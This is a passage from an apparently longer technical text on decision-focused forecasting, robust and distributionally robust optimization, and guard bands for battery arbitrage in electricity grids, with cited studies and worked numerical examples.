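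Suppose real demand was 98 and then 118, so the schedule had a surplus in the first hour and a shortage in the second. One more unit would have cost 0.5 in the first hour and saved 50 in the second. Raising the first hour's forecast by 1 would therefore have saved 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 24.75. Training raises that forecast, even though demand in that hour was below the target, because the plants need to start from a higher output to reach the second hour's peak. A pinball loss applied to the first hour alone would have lowered the forecast.

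The method works only if the schedule changes smoothly with the forecast. Xu and Teng (2026), in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, note that when costs are linear, the equations may not have a unique solution, which can make training unstable. Decisions to switch a plant on or off have no useful slope. The SPO+ loss from the routing problem doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that forecasts affect only the costs, whereas a demand forecast also changes which schedules are allowed.

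Training is slow here too, because the optimization problem has to be solved repeatedly. Engineers test these methods on standard model networks, whose size they give as a number of buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. The earlier studies with neural forecasts that Xu and Teng list used at most 14 buses. Xu and Teng handled 118 buses over a linked 24-hour schedule, partly by dropping every constraint that has no effect at the solution. The ramp limit, for example, would have no effect if the two targets were close together. Their fastest version cut one pass through the training data from 38.65 minutes to 9.55, while operating costs stayed similar to those with existing software.

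### The generator-scheduling experiment

Donti and colleagues trained their method on seven years of demand data from a real grid and tested it on the next 1.75 years. The network received the previous day's demand and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast and calendar information. The penalties were 50 for generating too little and 0.5 for generating too much, with a ramp limit of 0.4 between hours. A small quadratic penalty put the best schedule slightly below the 99th percentile of demand. These costs were a simplified stand-in for an operator's actual costs.

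Over ten runs, the network trained on dispatch cost had a penalty 38.6 per cent lower than the same network trained on squared error, although its forecasts were less accurate. A third network was trained on squared error with extra weight on days that had led to high penalties. Its results varied widely, but on average the network trained on dispatch cost did only 8.6 per cent better. These figures imply that reweighting alone cut the penalty by about 33 per cent.

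Asymmetric costs can't fully explain the 38.6 per cent, because the squared-error baseline already allowed for them. It scheduled close to the 99th percentile of a normal distribution around its forecast. But it used the same variance every day, and Donti and colleagues state that real demand is not normally distributed and that its variance changes. The safety margin was therefore probably too large on quiet days and too small on volatile ones.

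Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 2 on half of all days and 8 on the rest. Using a single variance for all days gives a margin of 13.6 and an average penalty of 10.5. Setting the margin separately for each kind of day lowers the average penalty by 36 per cent, to 6.7. The decision-focused network can achieve the same effect by raising its "average" forecast on volatile days. A model that forecasts the 99th percentile from the day's conditions could do the same, but the experiment didn't include one.

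The optimizer also had little opportunity to exploit errors, because it had to meet one total demand in every hour and couldn't switch to another option whose forecast looked better. The gain is therefore better evidence about a misspecified distribution than about the optimizer's curse. In the same paper's simulated inventory problem, ordinary fitting did best when a simple model was correct, and training on cost did much better when the model was wrong, as the comparison theorems in the routing section suggest.

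### Reserves on larger networks

Chen, Liu and Wu (2022), in *Towards Improving Operation Economics*, applied decision-focused training to unit commitment. They first fed various renewable forecasts for one day in 2020 into a dispatch model. Two forecasts had the same average error of 23.6 per cent, but the one that was too low raised costs by 2.2 per cent and the one that was too high by 3.8 per cent. The operator only had to turn some plants down after the low forecast, but had to start expensive quick-start units after the high one.

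Because on/off decisions have no useful gradient, Chen and colleagues wrote training as one large optimization problem with the operator's problem inside it. The outer problem chooses linear corrections to the operator's existing wind, solar and reserve forecasts so as to minimize the actual cost of the operator's decisions. The inner problem finds which generators the operator would commit given the corrected forecasts.

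On a 14-bus network with scaled Belgian data from four weeks of 2020, the method reduced costs by 2.54 per cent when trained on the previous seven days. Knowing the wind and solar output in advance, but keeping the usual reserves, would have saved 4.43 per cent. Chen and colleagues also trained the corrections separately:

| What the method adjusted | Saving |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar forecasts only | −0.02% |
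| Reserve requirements only | 1.77% |
| Both | 2.54% |

Most of the gain came from the reserves. The baseline set spinning and non-spinning reserves by a rule of thumb modeled on Californian practice, with 113 MW of each on average. The trained method used 93 MW of spinning and 65 MW of non-spinning reserve. A better rule for sizing reserves might have saved much of the same money.

Chen and colleagues then compared their method with stronger baselines on a 118-bus network, using one day from each of the four weeks. These baselines optimized the commitment either over many possible outcomes or against the worst outcome in a range. With suitable settings, all the methods reached similar costs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had no clear economic advantage. But it lets an operator keep its existing commitment program, which solves much faster than the alternatives.

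Dias Garcia and colleagues provide a cleaner test of what the gain is due to, because they simulated the demand at each bus. Their least-squares model had the correct form and recovered almost exactly the right coefficients, so misspecification could not explain any improvement. The baseline combined this forecast with reserves of 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which covers about 95 per cent of errors whatever a shortage costs. They compared it with learning only the reserves from operating cost, and with learning both the reserves and the demand forecast:

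| Network | Saving from learning reserves only | Saving from learning both |
|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 118 buses | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 300 buses | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 9,241 buses, based on the European grid | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| 13,659 buses, based on the European grid | 7.6% | 8.0% |

Changing the demand forecast added little once the reserves were right, except on the 300-bus network. When the method did change the forecast, it raised the predicted demand, much as California's operators do by hand. In one experiment the volatility of demand varied over time, and Dias Garcia and colleagues let the reserves vary with it. Raising the demand forecast then added much less benefit.

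This suggests that the costs are asymmetric. A percentile chosen from the actual costs would have been a fairer baseline than a fixed 1.96 standard deviations. It still would not determine where on the network to hold the reserve, which the trained method also learns. Learning both forecasts worked reliably with more than about 150 observations, but with 50 to 120 it often overfitted and gave erratic costs.

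*End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) also finds that most of the saving comes from reserves. Its baseline used the measured correlations between forecast errors in different places, while the trained method learned from dispatch cost which combinations of errors to protect against. The trained method reduced the cost by 4.5 per cent and the reserve from 1,572 to 956 MW. Spending on reserves fell by $4,310 an hour, while the cost of energy changed by less than $163. The trained reserves still covered about as many of the test cases as intended, so the saving did not come from simply accepting more risk.

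### European grids and an Italian microgrid

In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, Manoharan (2026) used real data from nine connected European countries and the four German grid areas. A neural network predicted the average and the spread of renewable output in each zone. Decision-focused training reduced the simulated dispatch cost by 2.82 to 5.19 per cent compared with training for accuracy.

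Each missing unit cost 80 in this study and each surplus unit 5, on top of the cost of generation. Both versions of the network committed to the forecast average minus one standard deviation, which is the 16th percentile of a normal distribution. The decision-focused version could shift its average or its spread to reach a cheaper percentile, but the accuracy-focused version couldn't adapt its margin to the costs. The study had no baseline whose margin was also tuned, so its results don't separate the benefit of training through the optimizer from that of choosing a better percentile.

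Manoharan also tested whether it helps to know that forecast errors in neighboring zones tend to occur together. He gave the optimizer sets of past errors, either intact or with each zone's errors shuffled separately, which removes the link between zones but leaves each zone's own errors unchanged. The largest saving from keeping the link was 0.64 per cent, which he found only after making the errors eight times their real size. In a single exploratory run, improving a standard score of forecast accuracy by 12 per cent changed the cost by less than 0.1 per cent. These results apply to dispatch in a single period, without ramp limits or separate reserves.

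Manoharan cites a concurrent study by Zhou and colleagues that did include reserves. In that study, on a 14-bus network, decision-focused training saved between 0.80 and 2.02 per cent.

The largest saving in this group occurred where shortages were most likely. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) studied an experimental microgrid, or small local power network, in Milan. It has solar panels, a battery and electric-vehicle chargers. The operator fixes the battery's schedule a day ahead, using forecasts of demand and solar output. Once the actual values are known, the operator can only buy or sell power through the grid connection or cut off some demand.

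Training on operating cost saved 3.78 per cent with a normal grid connection and 30.60 per cent with a restricted one, and almost eliminated power cuts. The baseline was trained on squared error and planned as if its forecasts were exact, so it kept no margin against a shortage. Asymmetric costs could explain most of the difference. A percentile forecast would have been the natural comparison, although a single percentile can't fully capture how a battery links decisions across hours.

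### A battery that did more harm than good

In *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how to schedule a large battery that has to smooth out differences between renewable output and what the grid needs. Surplus power raises the grid's frequency and a deficit lowers it, and the model penalizes both equally. The schedule covers 48 hours and stays fixed while the real wind and solar output varies.

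The battery can't charge and discharge at once, so this is another problem with on/off decisions. Meng and colleagues therefore estimate the slope by adding random noise to the forecast, solving the battery problem again and measuring how the real cost changes. They average several such trials to find which way to move the forecast.

They used measured German wind and solar output, scaled down to a small system, and simulated the battery and the frequency. The averages over 100 test periods and five training runs were:

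| Method | Forecast error (MW) | Total frequency deviation (Hz·h) | Regret | Energy through the battery (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No battery control | – | 0.099 | 114.7 | 0 |
| Accuracy-focused training | 9.73 | 0.101 | 128.4 | 204 |
| Decision-focused training with a simplified battery | 9.76 | 0.100 | 123.7 | 195 |
| Accuracy-focused training, optimized over ten error scenarios | 9.73 | 0.096 | 100.3 | 199 |
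| Decision-focused training with the exact battery | 11.00 | 0.095 | 97.7 | 79 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.076 | 0 | 397 |

Treating the most accurate forecast as exact gave a frequency deviation 2.8 per cent larger than leaving the battery idle. Decision-focused training with the exact battery model had the largest forecast error, but its frequency deviation was 3.5 per cent smaller than with an idle battery. Differentiating through a simplified battery model that omitted the on/off decisions did not beat leaving the battery idle.

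Even with symmetric costs, a schedule based on a single forecast can bring less benefit than the forecast implies. Suppose the forecast is a surplus of 5 MW, and the actual value is equally likely to be 10 MW higher or lower. The result is a surplus of 15 MW or a deficit of 5 MW, an average imbalance of 10 MW. If the forecast were right, charging the battery at 5 MW would remove the imbalance. With the error, charging leaves a surplus or deficit of 10 MW, so the average imbalance is still 10 MW. The battery must also release that energy in another hour, where it may make an imbalance worse.

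The ten-scenario method used the same accuracy-focused forecasts but optimized the schedule over ten versions of them, each with errors like those seen in earlier data. This change alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from decision-focused training, in both frequency deviation and regret, so most of the harm came from treating the forecast as exact. The optimizer may also have favored hours whose forecasts exaggerated the imbalance, but the experiment doesn't measure that separately. Decision-focused training did slightly better than the scenario method while moving 60 per cent less energy through the battery.

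## Dispatching power against a range of forecast errors

The ten-scenario method in the battery experiment planned for ten versions of the forecast instead of one. Robust optimization also plans for several versions, but it picks the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost, regardless of how likely each version is.

Suppose a grid operator can contract one of two wind farms at the same price. The first farm's forecast is 100 MW but may be up to 30 MW too high. The second's is 90 MW and may be up to 10 MW too high. An optimizer that treats the forecasts as exact picks the first farm. A worst-case optimizer compares the lowest possible outputs, 70 MW and 80 MW, and picks the second. The first farm's 10 MW lead in the forecasts could easily be due to error, and relying on it no longer improves the optimizer's objective.

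As with shrinkage, the choice changes only because one forecast is less certain than the other. If both forecasts could be 30 MW too high, the optimizer would still choose the first farm, and only the guaranteed output would fall.

### A budget of shortfalls

Planning for every farm to fall short at once is expensive and usually unnecessary. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim therefore put a limit on how much can go wrong together. Take three wind farms, each with a forecast of 100 MW that may be up to 30 MW too high. Let zᵢ be the shortfall at farm i as a fraction of 30 MW. The uncertainty set, the collection of outcomes against which the operator plans, contains every combination with

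z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ Γ, where each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1

The number Γ is the budget. Guarding against a full shortfall at one farm takes 30 MW of reserve, at two farms 60 MW, and at all three 90 MW. A budget of one also covers a shortfall of 10 MW at each of the three farms.

If the farms differ in size, the worst case puts the budget on the largest possible shortfalls first. With 100 farms and a budget of ten, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which farms fail, far too many to list. Bertsimas and Sim avoid the list with linear duality, which here turns a search for the largest total into a search for the smallest bound on it. If dᵢ is the largest possible shortfall at farm i, the worst total equals

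min over λ ≥ 0 of Γλ + Σ max(dᵢ − λ, 0)

Here λ is the shadow price of the budget, the extra shortfall that one more unit of Γ would allow. For the three farms with Γ = 1, λ = 30 gives 30 MW and λ = 0 gives 90 MW, so the minimum is 30 MW. In a scheduling program, this formulation adds a few variables and linear constraints per farm, so a linear problem stays linear.

Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability that the protection fails. If the errors at n farms are independent, stay within their ranges and are symmetric around the forecasts, the chance that the total shortfall exceeds the reserve is at most

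exp(−Γ²/2n)

For a chance of at most 1 per cent, Γ has to be about 3.03√n. The saving depends on how many independent errors there are to cancel each other:

| Wind farms | Reserve against every shortfall | Reserve for a failure chance of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| 10 | 300 MW | 288 MW |
| 100 | 3,000 MW | 910 MW |
| 1,000 | 30,000 MW | 2,879 MW |

The bound is loose for small systems. With three farms and a budget of one, it allows a chance of failure as high as 85 per cent. If each error is equally likely to take any value from 30 MW too low to 30 MW too high, the actual chance is 17 per cent.

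Independence is the assumption that matters most for wind, because neighboring farms share their weather. If all 100 farms have the same error, equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, 910 MW of reserve falls short 35 per cent of the time instead of at most 1 per cent.

Symmetry is also doubtful once an optimizer chooses which farms to rely on, because the chosen farms' forecasts are more likely to be too high than too low. An analyst can reduce this problem by shrinking the forecasts and centering the ranges on the shrunken values, though that again needs a reasonable prior.

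Bertsimas and Sim use "the price of robustness" for the performance given up for protection, measured as if the forecasts were right. In their example, the decision-maker chooses from 200 items of uncertain weight to maximise total value while keeping total weight within a limit. Full protection against exceeding the limit lowered the total value by 5.5 per cent, while accepting a chance of up to 0.57 per cent of exceeding it lowered the value by only 1.54 per cent.

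### Robust unit commitment in New England

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues applied such a budget to the New England grid in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (2013). The operator commits plants a day ahead and sets their output later, so the model has three layers:

min over commitments of [start-up costs + max over demand in the set of (min dispatch cost)]

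"Demand" here means demand at each location, net of wind output. The model is called adaptive because the inner minimum lets the operator respond to whatever demand occurs. Without that minimum, a single schedule would have to suit every outcome and would be far too cautious.

The method alternates between two problems. The first is to find the demand pattern that would cost the most under the current commitment. The second is to find a new commitment that works for all the patterns found so far. The process stops when no new pattern raises the cost. Finding the worst pattern is hard, and Bertsimas and colleagues solved that problem approximately.

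They compared this with the usual practice of scheduling for the forecast and requiring a fixed total reserve. A fixed total can leave the reserve in the wrong place. Suppose the spare capacity is in the north of the region, the line to the south is already full, and wind output in the south falls 30 MW short. The schedule meets the reserve requirement, but the operator can't get the reserve power to the south. The robust model explicitly includes a southern shortfall, so its schedule commits a plant that can cover it.

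In simulated dispatch, the robust commitments cost less on average than the reserve rule, by a few per cent at most. The reserve rule's costs varied much more from one outcome to another because it occasionally led to very expensive emergency measures. Moderate budgets did better on average than full protection.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from countering the optimizer's curse. A better rule for the size and location of reserves could have provided much of the benefit, as in the experiments with trained reserves. The similar costs in Chen and colleagues' 118-bus comparison also suggest that worst-case planning has no special advantage over well-tuned alternatives.

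ISO New England, the region's grid operator, calls the savings "sizable" in an undated notice published by ESIG, an association of engineers who work on integrating renewable power. The operator writes that it is putting the method into practice in its "Do Not Exceed" work. A do-not-exceed limit is the highest output the grid can accept from a wind farm without endangering reliability.

The 2013 model is too optimistic in one respect, because its inner minimization sets the whole day's output after the whole day's demand is known. A real operator has to set output at noon without knowing demand at 6 p.m. Because of ramp limits, plants have to start increasing output before anyone knows whether a possible evening jump in demand will happen.

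In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2015), Lorca, Sun and colleagues let each decision depend only on what the operator has seen by then. There are far too many possible histories to choose the best response to each, so they use simplified affine policies, in which each plant follows a linear rule. For example, three plants might always cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of any shortfall, so a 30 MW shortfall raises their output by 15, 9 and 6 MW. The optimizer then only has to choose the rules. On a 118-bus test network and a real system with 2,736 buses, Lorca and colleagues found that their model significantly outperformed both forecast-based scheduling and the earlier two-stage robust models in both cost and reliability.

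### Worst cases close to the data

A budgeted set doesn't record how often shortfalls occur, so one that occurs every week counts the same as one that has never occurred if both are in the set. Distributionally robust optimization uses the recorded frequencies but allows for them being somewhat wrong. It considers a range of candidate distributions, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the ambiguity set, and picks the action with the best worst-case average over that set.

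One popular ambiguity set is a ball around the distribution of the recorded data, measured in the Wasserstein distance. This distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it moves. The ball of radius ε contains every distribution that can be reached from the data's distribution with an effort of at most ε. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows how to compute worst cases over this ball efficiently for many problems.

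Suppose an operator has ten days of wind records, with a total shortfall of 0 MW on five days, 10 MW on two, 20 MW on two and 40 MW on one. Each day has a probability of one tenth, so moving the worst day from 40 to 70 MW takes an effort of 30/10 = 3 MW. The resulting distribution is inside any ball with a radius of 3 MW or more.

The set contains infinitely many distributions, so the operator can't check them one at a time. Duality again replaces the search with a price. Write ℓ(ξ) for the cost of a given schedule when the shortfall is ξ, and ξ̂ᵢ for the recorded shortfalls. The worst-case average cost is

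min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/N) Σ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ|ξ − ξ̂ᵢ|]

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance that a record moves. For each record separately, the inner maximum gives the most cost a move could add after subtracting the penalty. If λ is too low, moving records far away adds more cost than the penalty subtracts, and the expression becomes very large. If λ is higher than necessary, no record moves but the first term grows. The best λ balances these two effects, and under mild conditions the minimum over λ equals the maximum over distributions.

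Now suppose that each MW of reserve costs 6 and each MW of uncovered shortfall costs 50. With reserve r, the cost is

ℓ(ξ) = 6r + 50 max(ξ − r, 0)

On the recorded data, a reserve of 20 MW has the lowest average cost. The reserve itself costs 120, and it leaves 20 MW uncovered on one day in ten, which brings the average to 220. In the dual formula, moving a shortfall upward adds at most 50 per MW. Unlimited movement is profitable for any λ below 50, and λ = 50 is the smallest value that makes all movement unprofitable. The worst-case average cost is therefore 50ε + 220.

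Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a general version of this. For a convex cost and unknowns that can take any value,

worst-case average = recorded average + κε

where κ is the steepness of the cost, the most it can change when the unknown changes by one unit. The worst case over the ball is thus a penalty on sensitivity to the data. Kuhn and colleagues describe deep connections of this kind with regularization.

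### Why the reserve doesn't change

In the reserve example, κ is 50 whatever reserve the operator chooses, so the penalty adds the same amount to every option and the operator still chooses 20 MW. The same holds for the newsvendor problem, which includes the single-hour schedule with penalties of 50 and 0.5. A larger radius raises the promised cost but leaves the schedule at the same percentile of the recorded demand. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit Vishal Gupta with the observation, suggest this might explain why plain optimization on the records does surprisingly well in such problems.

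The result assumes that the shortfall has no upper limit, so the worst case is sometimes a tiny probability of a shortfall too large for any reserve to cover. Three farms that can each lose at most 30 MW can't lose more than 90 MW in total. With that limit, the reserve stays at 20 MW as long as the radius is below 6.4 MW. Above 6.4 MW, it jumps to 90 MW, because a 90 MW reserve always costs 540, while the worst-case average cost of a 20 MW reserve is more than 540.

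The penalty changes the decision more gradually when the decision affects the steepness. Suppose an electricity retailer needs 100 MWh and can split the order between two suppliers, whose recorded prices average 20 and 21. If the retailer buys x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second, and measures changes in the pair of prices by straight-line distance, the steepness is √(x₁² + x₂²). This is 100 if the retailer buys everything from one supplier and about 71 if it splits the order equally.

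| Radius | Bought from the first and second supplier | Cost at recorded prices | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 69 and 31 | 2,031 | 2,182 |
| 5 | 57 and 43 | 2,043 | 2,400 |

As the radius grows, the order approaches an even split, so a small price advantage is no longer enough to win all of it. A robust investor's holdings approach the equal-weight portfolio in the same way.

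But the split doesn't lower the retailer's average cost. If the recorded difference is pure noise, every split costs the same on average. If the difference is real, buying 31 MWh from the more expensive supplier costs 31 more. The split does protect the retailer against a large error in one price, and it makes the predicted cost less likely to be too low.

Routes and dispatch also differ in how hard they are to compute. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a two-stage problem with uncertain costs can be written as a linear program of manageable size, at least when distance is measured suitably. When demand is uncertain, it affects which schedules are allowed, and the program can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Large dispatch problems therefore generally need approximations.

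### Fitting the set to past errors

The operator still has to choose the shape of the uncertainty set. Independent ranges for each farm form a box, which includes the case where every farm has its worst error at once. An ellipsoid can use the measured correlations instead. If e lists the errors at the farms and S is their covariance matrix, the set is

e·S⁻¹e ≤ k²

and the largest total error inside it is k times the standard deviation of the total. Take two farms whose errors each have a standard deviation of 10 MW, and set k = 2. The ellipsoid requires 38 MW of reserve if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 28 MW if they are uncorrelated and 20 MW if the correlation is −0.5. A box that allows each farm two standard deviations requires 40 MW in all three cases.

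Past errors can also determine the set's size. The operator computes √(e·S⁻¹e) for each of 99 held-out days and sets k to the 95th smallest value. If the next day is like the held-out ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its error falls within the set at least 95 per cent of the time. This method, known as conformal calibration, works even if the errors aren't normally distributed or S is poorly estimated, though a poor estimate makes the set larger than necessary. But it requires conditions to stay the same, and the errors in the Texas data drift between seasons and years.

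An analyst can also train the set's shape on dispatch cost. The operator doesn't need to cover 95 per cent of all error combinations, because many are harmless. Training can shrink the set in harmless directions and extend it in directions where errors would overload a line or exhaust the reserve. The trained method in *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* in effect did this.

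Training the set on cost lets the optimizer exploit errors in the set instead of errors in the forecast. The training data contain only a few serious shortages, and a set that excludes a type of error absent from those data will appear to cost less. A sensible precaution is to train the set's shape on one part of the data and calibrate its size on another.

### Safe promises and good decisions

Researchers have proved that distributionally robust optimization is optimal for one goal, and that for a different goal it can't improve on choosing the action with the lowest average cost over the records.

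Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, measure "out-of-sample disappointment" by the probability that the real average cost exceeds the predicted one, not by the size of the gap. They require this probability to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of records T grows, whatever the true distribution. Among the methods that meet this requirement, they look for the one that predicts the lowest cost.

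The answer is a worst case over a ball, but with relative entropy in place of the Wasserstein distance. If outcome i has a share p̂ᵢ of the records and a probability pᵢ under another distribution, the relative entropy is

Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ)

and the ball contains every distribution for which this is at most r. Suppose shortages occurred on 10 of 100 recorded days, and the operator sets r = 0.03. The ball then includes distributions in which shortages occur on up to 19 per cent of days, and the operator bases the promised cost on that figure. The chance that the true frequency is higher than the promise allows is at most e^(−3), or 5 per cent. For small r, the safety margin is about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the recorded costs, so more variable costs need a larger margin.

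Because r is fixed, the margin never disappears. With 10,000 days of records and the same 10 per cent shortage rate, the operator would still plan for 19 per cent, although the chance of disappointment would be negligible.

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, considers regret instead. "Empirical optimization" is his name for choosing the action with the lowest average cost over the records. Many methods add some caution to it, controlled by a number λ that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The number could be the radius of a ball or the weight of a penalty. In a smooth problem with one decision, the chosen action then misses the best one by

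e + λK

where e is noise that averages zero and K is the direction in which caution pushes the decision. Regret is again about half the curvature H times the square of this error, so

average regret ≈ ½H(variance of e + λ²K²)

Caution shifts the average decision away from the best one without reducing the leading part of the noise. If the noise in a chosen reserve has a standard deviation of 4 MW, H = 1 and caution adds 3 MW, average regret rises from 8 to 12.5. Lam also proves that, in large samples, anyone who dislikes both high and variable regret should prefer the plain method, no matter how λ depends on the amount of data.

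His theorem needs a smooth problem and many more records than there are quantities to decide. Dispatch often meets neither condition, because some decisions are on/off and severe shortages are rare. The share portfolio shows how much the number of records matters. Under the same assumptions as before, with 25 assets and 120 months of data, shrinking the estimated returns by the best proportion cuts average regret by 84 per cent. The cut is 34 per cent with 1,200 months and 5 per cent with 12,000 months. The theorem describes the limit as the amount of data grows, but investors and grid operators are usually much closer to the 120-month case.

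Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, divide such gains into two classes. As the data grow, a first-order gain continues to cut regret by a meaningful proportion, while a higher-order gain, like the one from shrinking the portfolio, becomes negligible relative to total regret. They show that a broad class of methods, including distributionally robust ones, can give at most a higher-order gain unless the analyst adds correct information from outside the sample.

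Suppose an operator has 100 days of dispatch records but knows the average wind speed from decades of weather data. If the 100 days were unusually calm, the reserve calculated from them is probably too high, and the operator can correct for that. If the error in the reserve has a correlation of 0.8 with the error in the sample's average wind, the correction removes 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in the reserve. In a smooth problem, average regret falls by the same proportion. Statisticians use the same method in simulations and call it control variates. The correction must stay at full strength as records accumulate, whereas the adjustment usually recommended for robust methods shrinks.

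The information must also be relevant to the decision. Lam and Wang find that one common robust method can significantly improve ordinary least squares when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, but not when they are normal. The same method can significantly improve a regression that minimizes absolute errors when the errors are normal, but not when they are Laplace. In the two cases without a significant gain, the plain method is already maximum likelihood, which leaves little room for improvement. Their own method significantly reduced costs in eight of nine tests on newsvendor problems with real data, where the best order quantity also depended on observed conditions.

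### When caution costs money

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, show that the higher-order effect of worst-case optimization over a small ball raises average performance in some problems and lowers it in others. (SAA, or sample average approximation, is another name for empirical optimization.) In problems where it lowers the average, a little optimism helps, and choosing the action with the best *best-case* average over a small ball does better than SAA. They warn that optimistic decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model, and that it may be hard to tell from limited data which adjustment a problem needs.

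The main benefit of slight caution is usually steadier results. Suppose that relying on wind to a degree x earns an average profit of 2x − x², and that the standard deviation of the profit is proportional to x. The average is highest at x = 1. Reducing x to 0.9 lowers the average by only 1 per cent, because the curve is flat near its peak, but lowers the variance by 19 per cent. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) proves a general form of this result for smooth problems. The result fits the New England experiment, where costs became much steadier but the average improved only modestly.

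The theorems are therefore compatible. Van Parys and colleagues show how to choose a promised cost that will rarely prove too low, and Lam shows that the same caution shouldn't be expected to improve the decision when data are plentiful. In the simple reserve problem without an upper limit, for example, a Wasserstein ball raises the promised cost by 50ε but doesn't change the reserve, and therefore doesn't change the regret.

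### Choosing the radius

In theory, the radius could follow from a required level of confidence. For a Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − β, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a sufficient radius of

ε = [log(c₁/β)/(c₂N)]^(1/max(m, 2))

once N is large enough. Here m is the number of uncertain quantities, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how rapidly extreme values become rare. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) With one uncertain quantity, halving the radius takes four times as many records. With 24 hourly demands, it takes 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as many.

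Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice. The constants are larger than necessary, and the promise can hold even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. The formula also doesn't use the information in the records about the problem. They suggest trying a range of radii and comparing the resulting decisions on held-out data.

They tested this on a simulated market of ten assets with 30, 300 or 3,000 records. As the radius grew from zero, the portfolios' average performance improved up to a critical value and then got worse. The probability that a portfolio would do at least as well as predicted rose towards 1 near the same value. When they chose the radius by fitting on 80 per cent of the data and testing on the rest, the robust portfolios tended to outperform those from plain optimization. Plain optimization overestimated how well its portfolios would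 do, especially with few records, whereas the robust method generally underestimated it.

Five-part cross-validation improved the portfolios slightly and made their promised costs considerably more reliable. The method averages the best radii from the five trials, then solves the problem again with all the data. The whole process takes about five times as much computation. The score used to select a radius is likely to be too favorable, so an operator who wants an unbiased estimate of the final cost needs another held-out dataset.

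The operator also has to decide what the radius is for. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* reports examples in which a fixed 90 per cent confidence level, chosen without regard to the data or the costs, led to very cautious decisions, but choosing the radius with the best estimated average often gave too little protection. Gotoh, Kim and Lim recommend using the bootstrap to estimate both the average and the variance of performance at each radius, so that the decision-maker can see how much average performance they would give up for each reduction in variance.

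## Trading a battery on forecast electricity prices

A battery owner can make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. In a day-ahead market, the exchange announces the next day's prices only after traders submit their bids, so the owner must use forecasts to choose when to trade. Because the battery can trade in any hours or stay idle, its optimizer tends to pick the hours with the largest forecast errors. An optimizer that schedules power stations has less freedom to do this because it must meet demand in every hour.

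Suppose tomorrow's price will be the same in all 24 hours, so no trade can make money. Each hour's forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 per MWh. The battery loses no energy and starts the day half full, so it can buy or sell first. Fees and wear cost 5 for each MWh bought and sold. On average, the highest of the 24 forecasts is 19.5 above the true price and the lowest is 19.5 below it. The optimizer buys in the hour with the lowest forecast and sells in the hour with the highest. The average forecast spread is 39, so the forecast profit is 34 per MWh after costs, but the trade loses 5. Average disappointment is 39, and regret is 5 because the best action was to do nothing.

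This happens almost every day. Even if trading cost 20 per MWh, the forecast spread would fall below that on fewer than one day in a thousand. The disappointment is twice that of a firm choosing among 24 equally good projects, because the battery sells in the most overestimated hour and buys in the most underestimated one. A battery that takes four hours to fill has to buy in the four hours with the lowest forecasts and sell in the four with the highest, but the average forecast spread between them is still about 29.

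As with projects, errors that every option shares do no harm. A correlation of 0.75 between every pair of errors halves the average forecast spread to 19.5. Real prices also differ between hours, so a real battery makes money on some trades and loses it on others that only looked profitable in the forecast.

### Guard bands

In *Mitigating the Optimizer's Curse in Forecast-Driven Battery Arbitrage via Conservative Guard Bands* (2026), Matsumoto and Sasanuma propose making the optimizer more pessimistic about each trade. Matsumoto Lab's *Battery Storage Operation Simulator (Beta)* applies the method to price forecasts for the Japanese power exchange. It lowers the forecast price for selling and raises it for buying, by amounts based on past forecast errors. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), Mukherjee and Panda summarize the results as showing that forecast noise leads to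 excessive trading and that guard bands reduce it.

With a guard band of g on each side, the battery trades only if

forecast spread > trading cost + 2g

With g at the 95th percentile of past errors, the battery in the equal-price example still trades on 53 per cent of days. That percentile is 16.4, so the forecast spread has to exceed 37.9 before the battery trades. Like an ordinary confidence interval for a winning project, this margin ignores selection, because the battery picks the hours with the most extreme forecasts. Raising g to the 99th percentile, 23.3, cuts trading to 5 per cent of days.

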